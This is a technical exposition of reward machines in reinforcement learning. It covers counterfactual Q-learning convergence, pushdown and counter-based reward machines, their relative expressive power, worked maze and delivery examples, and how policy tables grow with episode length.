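Bester and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning. The rewards must be bounded, and the agent must update every estimate infinitely often. The learning rate for each estimate must shrink slowly enough that the rates add up to infinity but fast enough that their squares have a finite sum. A fixed rate such as 0.5 doesn't meet this condition.

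Counterfactual updates make it easier to update everything infinitely often. If the loops cover all configurations, the agent only has to keep trying every action in every environment state, not separately for each count.

The proof relies on Watkins and Dayan's 1992 result for Q-learning, which requires the next state in each update to come from the right probability distribution. As with finite reward machines, one real step is a valid sample for every configuration.

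This assumes that the machine's configuration gives the agent no further information about what the environment will do next. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) deals with environments whose transition probabilities differ between phases. A real step is then a valid sample only for automaton states in the same phase. If the agent is wrong about the phase, it updates all the automaton states in the phase it assumed with a sample from the wrong distribution.

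The letter task has a similar problem, because the agent observes only its position and the letter there, not how many As remain. In one of the thesis experiments, *N* is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The probability that the agent's next visit to the shared cell shows A then depends on the counter. It is 1 if the agent has seen no As so far, 2/3 after one, 1/2 after two, and 0 after three. When the agent finds an A on its first visit, the algorithm also updates the row for a counter at 3, where the letter would have been B.

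This probably does little harm here, because the agent should go back to the same cell whichever letter it will find. But the convergence theorem doesn't cover this case unless *s* includes the number of As remaining. Plain Q-learning avoids the problem because it updates only the configuration the machine is really in.

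## Reward machines with a stack

A stack is a memory where the machine can add or remove symbols only at the top, and can read only the top symbol. This suits the maze task because the agent has to undo its moves in reverse order, and the last move recorded is on top. A pushdown reward machine, as Varricchione and colleagues define it, is a reward machine with one stack.

### Pushing, popping and silent moves

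The definition adds two things to an ordinary reward machine: a stack alphabet Γ, which is the finite set of symbols the stack can hold, and an initial symbol *Z* from Γ, which is on the stack at the start. The next move depends on the machine's state *u*, the event σ and the top symbol *z*:

δᵤ(*u*, σ, *z*) = (*u′*, ζ′), where the string ζ′ replaces *z* on the stack

δᵣ(*u*, σ, *z*) = the reward, which is a number

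Stack strings list the top symbol first. If the top symbol is *z*, pushing *a* replaces *z* with *az*, popping replaces it with the empty string, and leaving the stack unchanged replaces it with *z*. One move can push several symbols but pop only one. A configuration is a pair (*u*, ζ), where *u* is the machine state and ζ is the full stack contents. Symbols below the top have no effect on the machine until they reach the top.

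If no move ever removes *Z*, it marks the bottom of the stack. When *Z* is on top, the stack is otherwise empty, and the machine can check for this just as a counter machine can check for zero.

To remove three symbols after one event, the machine pops one as it reads the event and the other two on silent moves. In an earlier version of their paper, Varricchione and colleagues specify that an environment step lasts until the machine has no silent moves left to make. They are less clear about rewards on those moves. Their product process counts only the reward for the move that reads the event, but their method for turning a one-counter machine into a stack machine sometimes gives a reward on the last silent move. A program therefore has to add up the rewards from all the moves in a step.

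### Why the machine must be deterministic

A stack machine could have a choice between two moves for the same state, event and top symbol, or between reading the next event and making a silent move. The standard definition of a deterministic machine, given in Bulín's (2026) lecture slides *Equivalence of PDA and CFG, Deterministic PDA*, excludes both. Varricchione and colleagues exclude the first by making δᵤ a function, which returns a single result. They exclude the second by requiring that if the machine has a silent move for state *u* and top symbol *z*, it has no event-reading move for that pair.

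The definition also permits moves that ignore the top symbol. Such a move could conflict with one that requires a particular symbol on top, so a designer should either avoid these moves or make sure the two never apply together.

A reward machine needs to be deterministic because it has to output a number at every step. If two moves with different rewards were possible, the history would no longer determine the reward. The product process would fail too, because each possible next configuration would get the full probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the probabilities would add up to more than 1. An automaton that only recognises strings can be nondeterministic, because it accepts a string if at least one sequence of choices ends in an accepting state.

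Determinism guarantees at most one move, but a machine may still have none. Roberts, in *CS 360*, a set of course notes, describes how a deterministic stack machine can get stuck because a rule is missing or the stack is empty, and how it can run forever on silent moves. The repair has three parts:

- Add a rejecting state and send every missing case there.
- Put an extra symbol under the stack, so that the machine can detect when it has removed everything else.
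- Find each silent move that can bring the machine back to the same state with the same symbol on top and nothing below it removed, and redirect that move to the rejecting state.

In a reward machine, the rejecting state becomes a terminal state, and the designer must choose the agent's reward for entering it.

### Palindromes with and without a marked middle

Determinism limits what a stack machine can recognise. Bulín gives a deterministic machine with three states and twelve transitions that recognises palindromes of 0s and 1s with a letter *c* in the middle, such as 01*c*10. In the first state, it pushes every 0 and 1. The *c* moves it to the second state without changing the stack. There it pops the top symbol each time the next letter matches it. Once *Z* is on top, a silent move takes the machine to the accepting state.

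For 01*c*10, the stack goes from *Z* to 0*Z* to 10*Z*, stays the same at *c*, then returns to 0*Z* and finally *Z*. For 01*c*0, the machine gets stuck at the final 0 because the top of the stack is 1.

Without the *c*, the input has no marker for where the machine should stop pushing and start popping. A nondeterministic machine can guess where the middle is. Leiden University's *Automata Theory* (2023) shows all the choices of such a machine on the string *baab*. The middle could be any of the four letters or any of the five positions before, between and after them, and only one of these nine guesses leads to acceptance.

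Bulín states that no deterministic stack machine recognises even-length palindromes that have no mark at the midpoint. The reason is roughly that the machine must accept the palindrome 0ⁿ110ⁿ as soon as it ends, and to compare the second run of 0s with the first, it must pop its record of the first. If the string then continues to form the longer palindrome 0ⁿ110ⁿ0ⁿ110ⁿ, the machine needs *n* again but no longer has a record of it.

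In the maze, the treasure marks the middle of the agent's path. Suppose a designer instead wants to reward an agent for exploring as far as it likes and then retracing its path. After "up, down", the agent may have finished a round trip of one step each way, or it may still be on its way out, since "up, down, up, down" is also a valid round trip. The designer can remove this ambiguity by adding a signal to the labelling function, such as a button that the agent presses when it turns back.

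### The maze task step by step

In the grammar for the maze, a round trip *P* is either the treasure alone or a move, a shorter round trip and the opposite move. Suppose the agent reaches the treasure by the path "up, up, left, up". With *S* for the whole task, the grammar builds the full string from the outside in, adding one move and its opposite each time:

*S* → *P* exit
→ up *P* down exit
→ up up *P* down down exit
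→ up up left *P* right down down exit
→ up up left up *P* down right down down exit
→ up up left up treasure down right down down exit

The machine reads this string from left to right. Varricchione and colleagues use two non-terminal states, called "outward" and "returning" here, and two terminal ones, "done" and "failed". An event is a set of propositions, so the machine reads "treasure" and "exit" in the same events as the moves that reach those cells.

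| State | Event | Stack | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| outward | a direction | push it | outward | 0 |
| outward | a direction, treasure | push it | returning | 0 |
| returning | the opposite of the top symbol | pop | returning | 0 |
| returning | the opposite of the top symbol, exit | pop | done | 1 |
| returning | any other direction, with or without exit | pop | failed | −1 |

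On the path above, the machine runs as follows, with the top of the stack on the left.

| Step | Event | State after | Stack after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | outward | *Z* | |
| 1 | up | outward | up *Z* | 0 |
| 2 | up | outward | up up *Z* | 0 |
| 3 | left | outward | left up up *Z* | 0 |
| 4 | up, treasure | returning | up left up up *Z* | 0 |
| 5 | down | returning | left up up *Z* | 0 |
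| 6 | right | returning | up up *Z* | 0 |
| 7 | down | returning | up *Z* | 0 |
| 8 | down, exit | done | *Z* | 1 |

With γ = 0.9, this run is worth 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 at the start.

Now suppose the agent goes down again at step 6 instead of right.

| Step | Event | State after | Stack after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | down | returning | left up up *Z* | 0 |
| 6 | down | failed | up up *Z* | −1 |

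The top symbol is "left", so only "right" is correct. Any other move ends the task at once with a penalty, discounted to −0.9⁵ ≈ −0.59 at the start, even if that move would have led to the exit just as quickly. An agent that picks directions at random has one chance in 256 of retracing four moves. Early in training, an agent that finds the treasure therefore usually receives a penalty that it would have avoided by wandering until the episode ended.

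The designer must settle a few details that are missing from the published machine. Its stack alphabet lists only the four directions, although the definition requires it to include *Z* too. The labelling function returns the chosen direction even if a wall stops the agent, so a failed move also adds a symbol to the stack. The machine has no rule for an outward step that passes back through the starting point.

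If the designer treats that last case as an ordinary push, the machine can give the reward too early. For example, if the agent goes up, down and then left to the treasure, one step right brings it back to the exit and gives it a reward of 1, although two moves are still on the stack. To prevent this, the machine can pop the symbol, go to a checking state, and make a silent move that gives a reward of 1 if *Z* is on top and otherwise goes back to the "returning" state. This fix has little effect on the final policy, because an agent on a shortest path to the treasure never passes through the start again.

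### Nested tasks and delivery lists

A stack also suits tasks that interrupt one another. Suppose an office agent is making coffee when the phone rings, and a courier arrives during the call. The agent has to deal with the courier, then finish the call, then the coffee. The machine pushes a symbol when a job starts and pops it when that job ends, so the job on top is always the one to finish next. If the agent ends the call while the courier is still waiting, the top symbol doesn't match, and the machine can give a penalty. Any two different sequences of unfinished jobs are distinguishable, so no finite machine is enough if interruptions can nest to any depth.

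*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* instead handles nesting by letting one finite reward machine call another. Varricchione and colleagues point out that no machine in such a hierarchy can call itself, even indirectly. This fixes the maximum nesting depth in advance.

They also designed a nested version of the maze. The agent first walks from the exit to a safe location. From there it fetches several treasures, one at a time, retracing its path to the safe location after each. When it has them all, an event signals this, and the agent retraces its first path to the exit. If that first path was "right, right", the stack holds "right right *Z*" when the agent reaches the safe location. Going up and then left to a treasure changes the stack to "left up right right *Z*", and the way back restores "right right *Z*". The first path stays at the bottom of the stack however many treasures the agent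 fetches.

In another of their tasks, the agent makes a series of deliveries in a given order. An event at the start of the episode determines the list of destination types, such as a shopping mall or a clothing store. The machine can push the whole list in one move, with the first delivery on top, and pop one symbol after each correct delivery. There may be several clothing stores, so the agent still has to choose which one to visit.

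A finite machine could do this too, because the lists have a fixed length, but it might need a state for each possible remaining list. With eight deliveries and three types of destination, there are 9,841 such lists, including the empty one. The stack machine needs only a few states, plus one rule for each starting list. However, if the machine also pushed new deliveries as they came in during the episode, the agent would have to make the newest delivery first.

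### The infinite product process

Each state of the product process is now a triple (*s*, *u*, ζ) of an environment state, a machine state and the contents of the stack. The transitions work as they do for an ordinary reward machine.

Without a limit on episode length, the stack can grow forever, so the product process has infinitely many states. If the environment has finitely many states, the states of the product process are still countable, which means they can be put in a numbered list. There are only finitely many stacks of each length, so the list can start with the states that have the shortest stacks and work upwards.

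An infinite number of states could be a problem for the theory, since the agent's goal is to maximise an expected discounted total, and that total has to exist in every state. It does, because the rewards are bounded. The reward for a step depends only on the machine state, the event and the top symbol. There are finitely many combinations of these, so some number *B* is at least as large as any reward or penalty. The discounted total can then never exceed

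*B* + γ*B* + γ²*B* + … = *B*/(1 − γ)

in size. With *B* = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 10, however tall the stack grows.

The same bound makes it possible to define the best achievable values. Suppose *v* assigns a provisional value to every state *x* of the product process. The Bellman operator *T* improves these values by looking one step ahead:

(*Tv*)(*x*) = max over actions *a* of the expected value of *r* + γ*v*(*x′*)

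If two sets of values *v* and *w* differ by at most *d* in every state, then *Tv* and *Tw* differ by at most γ*d*. This is because the rewards are the same in both, the values of the next states differ by at most *d* before discounting, and averaging or taking the maximum can't widen the gap. An operator that shrinks every gap like this is called a contraction, and applying it repeatedly leads to the same final values from any bounded starting point. With *B* = 1, γ = 0.9 and starting values of zero, the error after 44 rounds is at most 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, which is less than 0.1.

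None of this requires a finite number of states. In *Total Reward Criteria*, a survey of decision processes with countably many states, Feinberg confirms that bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1 are enough for the contraction. *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of the theory, including the existence of an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

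Both conditions matter. The earlier version of the pushdown paper allowed γ = 1, but the argument then fails, because a machine that gives a reward of 1 for every completed job could produce an infinite total. Silent moves can make the rewards unbounded. If a machine empties its stack on silent moves and gives a reward of 1 for each symbol, and the program sums these rewards, the reward for a single step can equal the stack's height.

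Optimal values exist, but an agent may not be able to compute them, because no program can apply *T* to infinitely many states or store a row for each. Limiting episode length makes the process finite again. Varricchione and colleagues also define policies that use only the top few symbols of the stack, which keeps the policy table finite even when episode length is unlimited.

### Counterfactual updates for stacks

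The first version of the pushdown paper left counterfactual updates to future research. The conference version adds an algorithm for them, called CpRM, which uses only the stacks that the agent has already observed, much as Bester and colleagues suggested for counter values. Looping over every possible stack, as the basic method for counters loops over every counter value, would make the algorithm unusable. With four directions and up to 20 moves on the stack, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks, and each real step would trigger an update for every one of them in each machine state.

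It follows the steps of Counterfactual Q-Learning, with the stack in place of the counters. It keeps a set *O* of observed stacks, which starts empty. Before each action, the algorithm adds the current stack to *O*. After the action, it makes one update for every pair of a non-terminal machine state and a stack in *O*.

The published pseudocode omits the step that replaces *s* with *s′*. It also applies δᵤ only once per update, so a program for a machine with silent moves has to carry out those moves before it looks up the value of the next configuration.

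Each real step triggers up to |*U*| × |*O*| updates, where *U* is the set of non-terminal states and *O* is the set of stacks observed so far. If the eight-step maze run is the agent's first episode, *O* contains one stack at step 1 and gains another at each of the next four steps. On the way back, the agent sees only stacks already in *O*. With two machine states, the formula gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 10, 10 and 10 updates, or 60 in total, compared with 8 in plain Q-learning. The actual total is slightly lower because the machine has no move for some pairs, such as "returning" with only *Z* on the stack.

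The set *O* carries over from one episode to the next, so training slows down as *O* grows. An agent that keeps trying new paths can add a stack at almost every step. After 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each, *O* could hold nearly 100,000 stacks, and each further step would trigger almost 200,000 updates. In the worst case, the total number of updates grows with the square of the number of steps.

Most of these updates are useless in the maze. If the agent always starts in the same cell and its moves always succeed, the stack determines its current cell, because the recorded moves lead there from the start. In the eight-step run, the five observed stacks belong to five different cells. So at each step, at most two updates, one for each machine state, concern configurations that could occur in the agent's current cell. The rest fill in rows that the agent will never use. Varricchione and colleagues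 found that CpRM often ran out of time in their maze experiments.

The delivery task is much better suited to the method, because the agent can be in the same place with many different lists still to complete. When it walks into a clothing store, it learns the value of that step for every observed list with a clothing store on top, and for every list on which that delivery would be a mistake. Few stacks occur in this task, since each is either a starting list or what remains of one after some deliveries.

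## What each kind of machine can and cannot express

Finite reward machines express the fewest rewards, followed by machines with one counter, machines with one stack, and machines with two or more counters. Each kind can express every reward that the previous kind can, and more.

| Machine | A reward it adds | Why the previous kind fails |
|---|---|---|
| one counter | *N* As, then B, then *N* Cs | it has too few states |
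| one stack | returning by the same path | its counter takes too few values |
| two counters | as many coffees as mail items, and as many deliveries as coffees | checking the stack erases it |

The last step in this order holds only if machines can make silent moves, which are moves made without reading an event. If they must make exactly one move per event, a machine with a stack and a machine with counters can each express some rewards that the other can't.

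### From one counter to one stack

A stack can simulate any single counter. Varricchione and colleagues give a general translation that uses two stack symbols. The symbol # always marks the bottom, and each □ above it stands for one unit, so a counter at 3 becomes the stack □□□#. The counter is at zero exactly when # is on top.

The machine adds *m* to the counter by pushing *m* copies of □ in one move. Subtraction takes more moves because each move can pop only one symbol. The translation adds *m* helper states for each rule that subtracts *m*, and the machine passes through them on silent moves. If the original rule subtracts 3 and leads from state *q* to state *q′*, a counter at 5 changes as follows.

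| Move | State after | Stack after |
|---|---|---|
| start | *q* | □□□□□# |
| reads the event | helper 1 | □□□□□# |
| silent | helper 2 | □□□□# |
| silent | helper 3 | □□□# |
| silent | *q′* | □□# |

The machine could also pop the first □ while it reads the event, which would save one helper state per rule. A rule that subtracts 1 would then need no silent move.

The translation covers only machines that output numbers. Varricchione and colleagues say this restriction loses no generality, citing a proof by Bester and colleagues, but that proof does not show that machines that output numbers can replace those that output reward functions.

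A single counter can't check that an agent returns by the same path. Each of the million or so paths of ten moves needs its own configuration, but a three-state machine whose counter rises by at most one per event can reach only 3 × 11 = 33 configurations in ten events.

Silent moves don't help a single counter much. Each silent move depends only on the machine's state and on whether the counter is at zero. If the machine makes more silent moves in a row than it has states, and the counter stays above zero, it revisits a state and starts to repeat a cycle. The cycle runs forever unless it lowers the counter, in which case it stops when the counter reaches zero. So in a machine that always finishes its silent moves, a long run of them can only count down. The counter still rises by at most a fixed amount per event, and the number of configurations grows only in proportion to the number of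 events.

### What a stack cannot check

A stack has room for the entire history, however long (*Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars*, 2019). But the machine can reach a symbol only by popping everything above it, so it can check only nested relationships, such as matching brackets.

In the harder office errand, the agent must make one coffee per item of mail and then one delivery per coffee. A stack machine can push a symbol for each item of mail and pop one for each coffee. When the coffees are finished, only the bottom symbol is left on the stack, so the machine has no record of how many deliveries should follow. It can't build a second record during the coffee stage, because new symbols would cover the ones it still has to pop.

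The pumping lemma, a standard result, shows that no stack machine can check that the numbers of mail, coffee and delivery events all match. In any language that a stack machine recognises, every long enough string contains two pieces, close together and not both empty, that can be repeated the same number of times without leaving the language. In a successful errand with long runs of mail, coffee and delivery events, two pieces that are close together can touch at most two of the three runs. Repeating them lengthens at least one run but leaves another unchanged, so the numbers no longer match.

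Two counters are enough for this errand, even without silent moves. They can also compare three counts when the events come in any order. *Reversible Computations of One-Way Counter Automata* (2022) describes a machine that checks whether a string has equally many *a*s, *b*s and *c*s. One counter holds the difference between the number of *a*s and *b*s, and the other holds the difference between *a*s and *c*s. The machine can handle negative differences by storing each sign in its state and only the size in the counter.

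### Coding a stack in two counters

With silent moves, two counters can also imitate a stack, by storing its contents as one large number. The method appears in a 1968 paper by Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg, *Counter Machines and Counter Languages*, which gives each symbol a digit and reserves 0 for a blank. With up = 1, down = 2, left = 3 and right = 4, a path in the maze becomes a number in base 5. To push a symbol, the machine multiplies the number by 5 and adds the new digit:

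up: 0 × 5 + 1 = 1
up: 1 × 5 + 1 = 6
left: 6 × 5 + 3 = 33

The machine uses the second counter to multiply. To get from 6 to 33, it takes one unit from the first counter and adds five to the second, and repeats this until the first counter is at zero. The second counter is then at 30, and the machine adds 3. The counters have now swapped roles, and the machine's state records which one holds the number.

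To pop a symbol, the machine divides by 5. It subtracts 1 at a time from the counter holding 33 and adds 1 to the other counter after every fifth subtraction. The other counter ends at 6, the code for the remaining stack, "up, up". The remainder is 3, so the top symbol was "left".

Reserving 0 prevents different paths from having the same code. In their maze experiments, Varricchione and colleagues coded the path in base 4 with up as 0, so "left" and "left, up" both have the code 2. The machine therefore also has to track the path's length.

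Silent moves are necessary because a transition can only add a constant that the designer chose in advance. Multiplying the counter's value therefore takes many silent moves, and more as the value grows. After 20 moves in the maze, the code is at least (5²⁰ − 1)/4, or about 24 trillion, and recording the next maze move takes at least that many silent moves. A computer making a billion silent moves per second would need more than six hours for this one environment step.

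Better codes exist, but none avoids exponential growth, because there are 4^*t* paths of *t* moves to tell apart. If a machine has |*U*| states and *k* counters that go no higher than *v*, then

|*U*| × (*v* + 1)^*k* ≥ 4^*t*

With three states, two counters and 20 moves, *v* must exceed 600,000. Fischer and colleagues used this argument to show that a machine with *k* counters needs at least about 2^(*n*/2*k*) steps to recognise palindromes of length *n*. Their palindromes have an ordinary letter in the middle instead of a special mark. The argument also works for the maze, because it requires only that different first halves need different endings.

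Adding counters makes each counter's value smaller. Fischer and colleagues show how to replace one counter with two that never exceed the square root of the original counter's value, without slowing the machine down. But the two counters must still take a different combination of values for each value of the original, so the number of configurations doesn't shrink.

Two stacks are enough to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a tape of unlimited length. One stack holds the tape to the left of the current position, and the other holds the tape to the right. Fischer and colleagues use three counters instead, one for each stack and one for the arithmetic. Two counters are enough if one of them holds the single number 2^*a* × 3^*b* × 5^*c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the values of the three counters. Adding one to *a* doubles this number, and *a*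 is zero when the number is odd. The number can become very large. For example, it is more than six trillion when *a* = 33, *b* = 6 and *c* = 0.

In principle, two counters with silent moves can express any reward that a program can compute. Bester and colleagues claim slightly more, that these machines can express every recursively enumerable language. But for some of these languages, any machine that accepts exactly the strings in the language runs forever on some strings outside it. A reward machine can't express these languages, because it has to finish its silent moves before the agent can receive its reward.

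### One move per event

In the product process of Bester and colleagues, the machine makes no silent moves. Such machines are called real-time machines, and they are much weaker than machines that can make silent moves. If no counter rises by more than *d* per move, a machine with *k* counters can reach at most |*U*| × (*dt* + 1)^*k* configurations in *t* events. For any fixed machine, this bound is polynomial in *t*, while the number of paths grows exponentially. The table compares the two for three-state machines with *d* = 1.

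| Moves | Possible paths | Configurations with 2 counters | Configurations with 10 counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 million | 363 | about 78 billion |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 1,323 | about 50 trillion |
| 40 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 5,043 | about 4 × 10¹⁶ |

Ten counters have enough configurations for paths of 20 moves, but not for paths of 40. Any fixed number of counters is too few for some path length, so no real-time counting machine can express the maze task for paths of every length. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) notes the same limit for palindromes.

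Real-time counters can still handle the office errand, which a stack can't. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) concludes that these machines do not fit into the traditional ranking of languages, which places a stack above a finite machine and below more general computers.

Without silent moves, every additional counter also adds expressive power. Suppose an agent counts the parcels in each of four rooms. An event then names one room, and the agent must make exactly one delivery for each parcel counted there. With 1 to 100 parcels per room, there are 100⁴ = 100 million combinations. Any two combinations can be told apart within 101 further events, one to name the room and up to 100 deliveries.

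Fischer and colleagues prove that three counters are too few for tasks like this. If counters change by at most one per move, a counter at 101 or more can't reach zero before the 101st event has been read, so all such values have the same effect. Each counter therefore has only 102 values that matter, and a machine with ten states and three counters can separate at most 10 × 102³ combinations, about 10.6 million. More states would help for 100 parcels, but not if their number has no limit. Four counters, one for each room, are enough.

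Some rewards need only one counter but also need silent moves. Suppose an agent earns credits each day and then spends some of them, and unspent credits expire overnight. The agent must never spend more than it earned that day. With silent moves, the machine can count the leftover credits down to zero before the next day begins.

Fischer and colleagues prove that no real-time counting machine can express this rule, however many counters it has. Their proof constructs a series of days that makes the counters useless one by one. On the first day, the agent earns so much that at least one counter rises very high. On later days it earns and spends much smaller amounts, so that counter can't get back to zero in time to affect anything. The second day makes another counter useless in the same way. Once every counter is too high, the machine has only its finite set of states to work with, and it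 can't distinguish two different amounts of credit.

They also note that an instruction to set a counter to zero would solve the problem, but the definition by Bester and colleagues only lets a transition add or subtract a fixed amount. A stack machine doesn't need silent moves, because each morning it can push a marker on top of the leftover credits and treat the marker as the bottom of the stack.

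### Other extensions of the reward machine

Not every extension of reward machines adds memory. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, finite machines call one another only to a fixed depth, so the hierarchy has finitely many configurations and can express only what a single finite machine can.

Hahn and colleagues prove that decision processes with this hierarchical structure are equivalent to finite ones but can be exponentially more compact. For example, suppose the lowest machine finishes after one A, and each machine above it calls the one below twice. With 20 levels above the lowest, the top machine finishes after 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 As. The hierarchy can do this with about 60 states, but a single finite machine would need more than a million.

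If machines can call themselves, the list of unfinished calls can grow without limit and works as a stack. Hahn and colleagues study environments with such recursion. In their battery example, the process makes a call for each unit of charge gained and returns from a call for each unit used, so the number of unfinished calls equals the charge. A single counter could also track the charge, because all the calls are of one kind.

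Numbers in the reward or in the rules do not necessarily add memory. *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) uses a number *d*, the agent's distance from its target. The machine gives a reward of −*d* at each step and changes state when *d* = 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* replaces the labelling function with arithmetic conditions on the environment state, such as whether a coordinate lies in a given range. Both designs have finitely many machine states, and their numbers describe only the present. If two histories lead to the same machine state and environment state, the same further steps earn the same rewards. Therefore, neither design can express the letter task unless the environment state already contains the count.

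Zhou and Li had earlier also used the name "symbolic reward machine", but for a very different design whose conditions and rewards can depend on everything that has happened in the episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* points out that a suitable reward function of this kind makes the machine unnecessary.

The Runtime Monitoring Language, which Donnelly and colleagues use to specify rewards, adds memory. A specification is a formula that can store values and changes after each event. The current formula serves as the machine's state. To check for *N* As followed by *N* Bs, the formula stores a number that rises with each A and falls with each B. This number has no limit, so there can be infinitely many possible formulas.

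Donnelly and colleagues do not establish exactly which rewards their machines can express. Their examples add one to a stored number, subtract one, and test whether it is above zero. If a formula can store several such numbers, these operations let it imitate any real-time counter machine whose counters change by one. The formula has a named part for each state and a stored number for each counter.

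Their events can also carry values. In one example, an agent that moves any distance north must next move the same distance south. A counting machine reads events from a finite list, so it would need a separate event for each distance. This advantage of the language is unrelated to the kind of memory the machine has.

### Comparing a count with a threshold

Donnelly and colleagues also claim that counting reward automata are cumbersome for their threshold task, in which the agent sees *N* As and then a B, and must go to C if *N* is less than *M* and to D otherwise. They argue that a counting machine needs about *M* branches (separate states or counters for different values of *N*). Because a zero-test can't compare a counter with *M*, they consider only using one state for each count, as in a finite machine, or *M* counters that the machine increments in turn.

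A single counter is enough if it counts down from *M*. All counters start at zero, so when the machine reads the first A, it both loads the counter and counts that A.

| State | Event | Counter | Change | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | A | zero | +(*M* − 1) | counting |
| counting | A | not zero | −1 | counting |
| counting | A | zero | none | counting |
| counting | B | not zero | none | C is next |
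| counting | B | zero | none | D is next |

After *N* As, the counter is at *M* − *N*, or at zero if *N* is at least *M*, so the zero-test at B correctly determines whether C or D is next. With *M* = 3 and two As, the counter is at 1, so C is next. With three As, it is at zero, so D is next, and any further As leave it at zero.

This machine satisfies the definition by Bester and colleagues because a transition may add any constant, no counter falls below zero, and the machine makes no silent moves. It has four non-terminal states whatever the value of *M*, and only the constant in the first rule changes. The claim that a counting machine needs about *M* branches is therefore wrong for this definition.

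That claim would be more accurate if counters could change by only one per move, as in the basic machines of Fischer and colleagues. Their method for converting larger changes into single steps stores a remainder in the machine's state, and doing that here would multiply the number of states by about *M*.

While the agent is seeing As, the counter can take any value from 0 to *M* − 1, so it has as many configurations as a finite machine would have states for this stage. The formula that Donnelly and colleagues wrote for the task can have more configurations, because its stored number keeps rising after it passes *M*. With a threshold of 3 and 500 As, the formula passes through about 500 versions, while the counter takes only three values.

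## How the policy table grows with episode length

A policy that depends on the machine's whole configuration needs a table row for every combination of environment state, machine state and memory contents. The numbers of environment and machine states don't depend on the episode length *n*, so all the growth comes from the memory. Varricchione and colleagues prove four results about this growth for tasks that a stack machine can express and episodes of at most *n* steps. Their measure of blow-up counts only the memory contents, because the machine's states multiply the table's size by a fixed number.

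### Policies that see the whole stack

The first result is an upper bound for full-stack policies. It uses three numbers besides *n*:

- |Γ| is the number of symbols in the stack alphabet.
- *m* is the largest number of symbols that one move can add to the stack.
- *e* is the largest number of silent moves that push symbols between one event and the next.

In each environment step, the machine makes one move that reads the event and at most *e* silent moves that push. Each move pushes at most *m* symbols, so the stack grows by at most *m*(*e* + 1) symbols per step, and its height after *n* steps is at most *h* = *nm*(*e* + 1). For example, if a machine pushes up to two symbols per move and makes one silent push per step, its stack can reach a height of 4*n*.

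There are |Γ|^*i* different strings of *i* symbols, so the number of possible stacks of height up to *h* is

1 + |Γ| + |Γ|² + … + |Γ|^*h* = (|Γ|^(*h* + 1) − 1)/(|Γ| − 1)

when |Γ| is at least 2. (Multiplying the sum by |Γ| and subtracting the original sum cancels all but two terms.) The blow-up is therefore at most of order |Γ|^(*nm*(*e* + 1)), which is exponential in *n*. If the alphabet has only one symbol, stacks differ only in height, and there are *h* + 1 of them.

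In the maze task, the machine pushes one of four directions per step and makes no silent pushes, so |Γ| = 4, *m* = 1, *e* = 0 and *h* = *n*. For *n* = 20, the formula gives 1,466,015,503,701 stacks. Γ here excludes the marker *Z*, which lies at the bottom of every stack and carries no information. Including *Z* would make |Γ| = 5, and the formula would give about 119 trillion because it would count strings with *Z* in the middle.

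On a grid of 25 cells, with two non-terminal machine states, the policy table has about 73 trillion rows. If each row holds four estimates of eight bytes, the table takes about 2.3 million gigabytes. The stack itself needs only 40 bits to hold 20 directions. A program can save storage by creating rows only when the agent reaches them, but the agent still has to gather experience for each row it uses.

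The bound can be much higher than the number of stacks that occur. Even in the maze, three quarters of the stacks have exactly 20 symbols, so the agent reaches them only as the episode ends and never acts on them. In the more extreme case of the delivery task, the machine pushes a list of eight destinations in one move, so *m* = 8. With three types of destination and a limit of 100 steps, the formula allows stacks of 800 symbols and gives a bound with 382 digits. But the machine pushes only once per episode, so at most 9,841 stacks can occur.

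### Policies that see only the top of the stack

A top-*k* policy distinguishes only strings of up to *k* symbols, so the same sum applies with *k* in place of *h*. The number of cases is (|Γ|^(*k* + 1) − 1)/(|Γ| − 1), or *k* + 1 if there is only one symbol, regardless of episode length.

| *k* | Cases with four directions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 21 |
| 5 | 1,365 |
| 10 | 1,398,101 |
| 20 | 1,466,015,503,701 |

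For *k* = 1, the five cases are the four directions and a stack with only *Z* left. The table for the 25-cell grid has 25 × 2 × 5 = 250 rows, whether episodes last 20 steps or 20,000. With *k* = 20, the policy uses the whole stack in a 20-step episode, so the limit doesn't make the table any smaller.

The number of cases grows exponentially with *k*, but for a fixed *k* it grows only polynomially with the size of the alphabet. With ten symbols, a top-1 policy distinguishes 11 cases, a top-2 policy 111 and a top-3 policy 1,111.

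The machine still stores the whole stack and uses it to determine the rewards. The policy uses only part of the stack, and whether that is enough for the agent to act optimally depends on the task.

### Policies that see the counters

Without silent moves, the number of combinations of counter values grows only polynomially in *n*. If each counter rises by at most 1 per step, one counter can take 21 values in 20 steps, and two counters can take 441 combinations of values.

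These numbers are far too small for the maze. To handle maze paths of every length, a counting machine has to encode the stack as a number and update that number on silent moves.

In their third result, Varricchione and colleagues show that for any task a stack machine can express, some counting machine also expresses it, with a blow-up of at most order |Γ|^(*nm*(*e* + 1)), the same bound as for full-stack policies. Their proof gives each possible stack its own combination of counter values, so there are no more combinations than stacks.

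With a suitable code, the two numbers are exactly equal. Fischer and colleagues, in an algorithm for a different kind of counter machine, read binary strings as numbers with the digits 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. The same idea works for four directions in base 4, with up = 1, down = 2, left = 3 and right = 4:

up: 0 × 4 + 1 = 1
up: 1 × 4 + 1 = 5
left: 5 × 4 + 3 = 23

Every whole number from 0 upwards encodes exactly one path. The largest code for 20 moves is 1,466,015,503,700, for the path that goes right every time. The counter can therefore take 1,466,015,503,701 values, one for each stack. The machine uses a second counter for the arithmetic. If it returns each result to the first counter, the second is back at zero whenever the policy acts.

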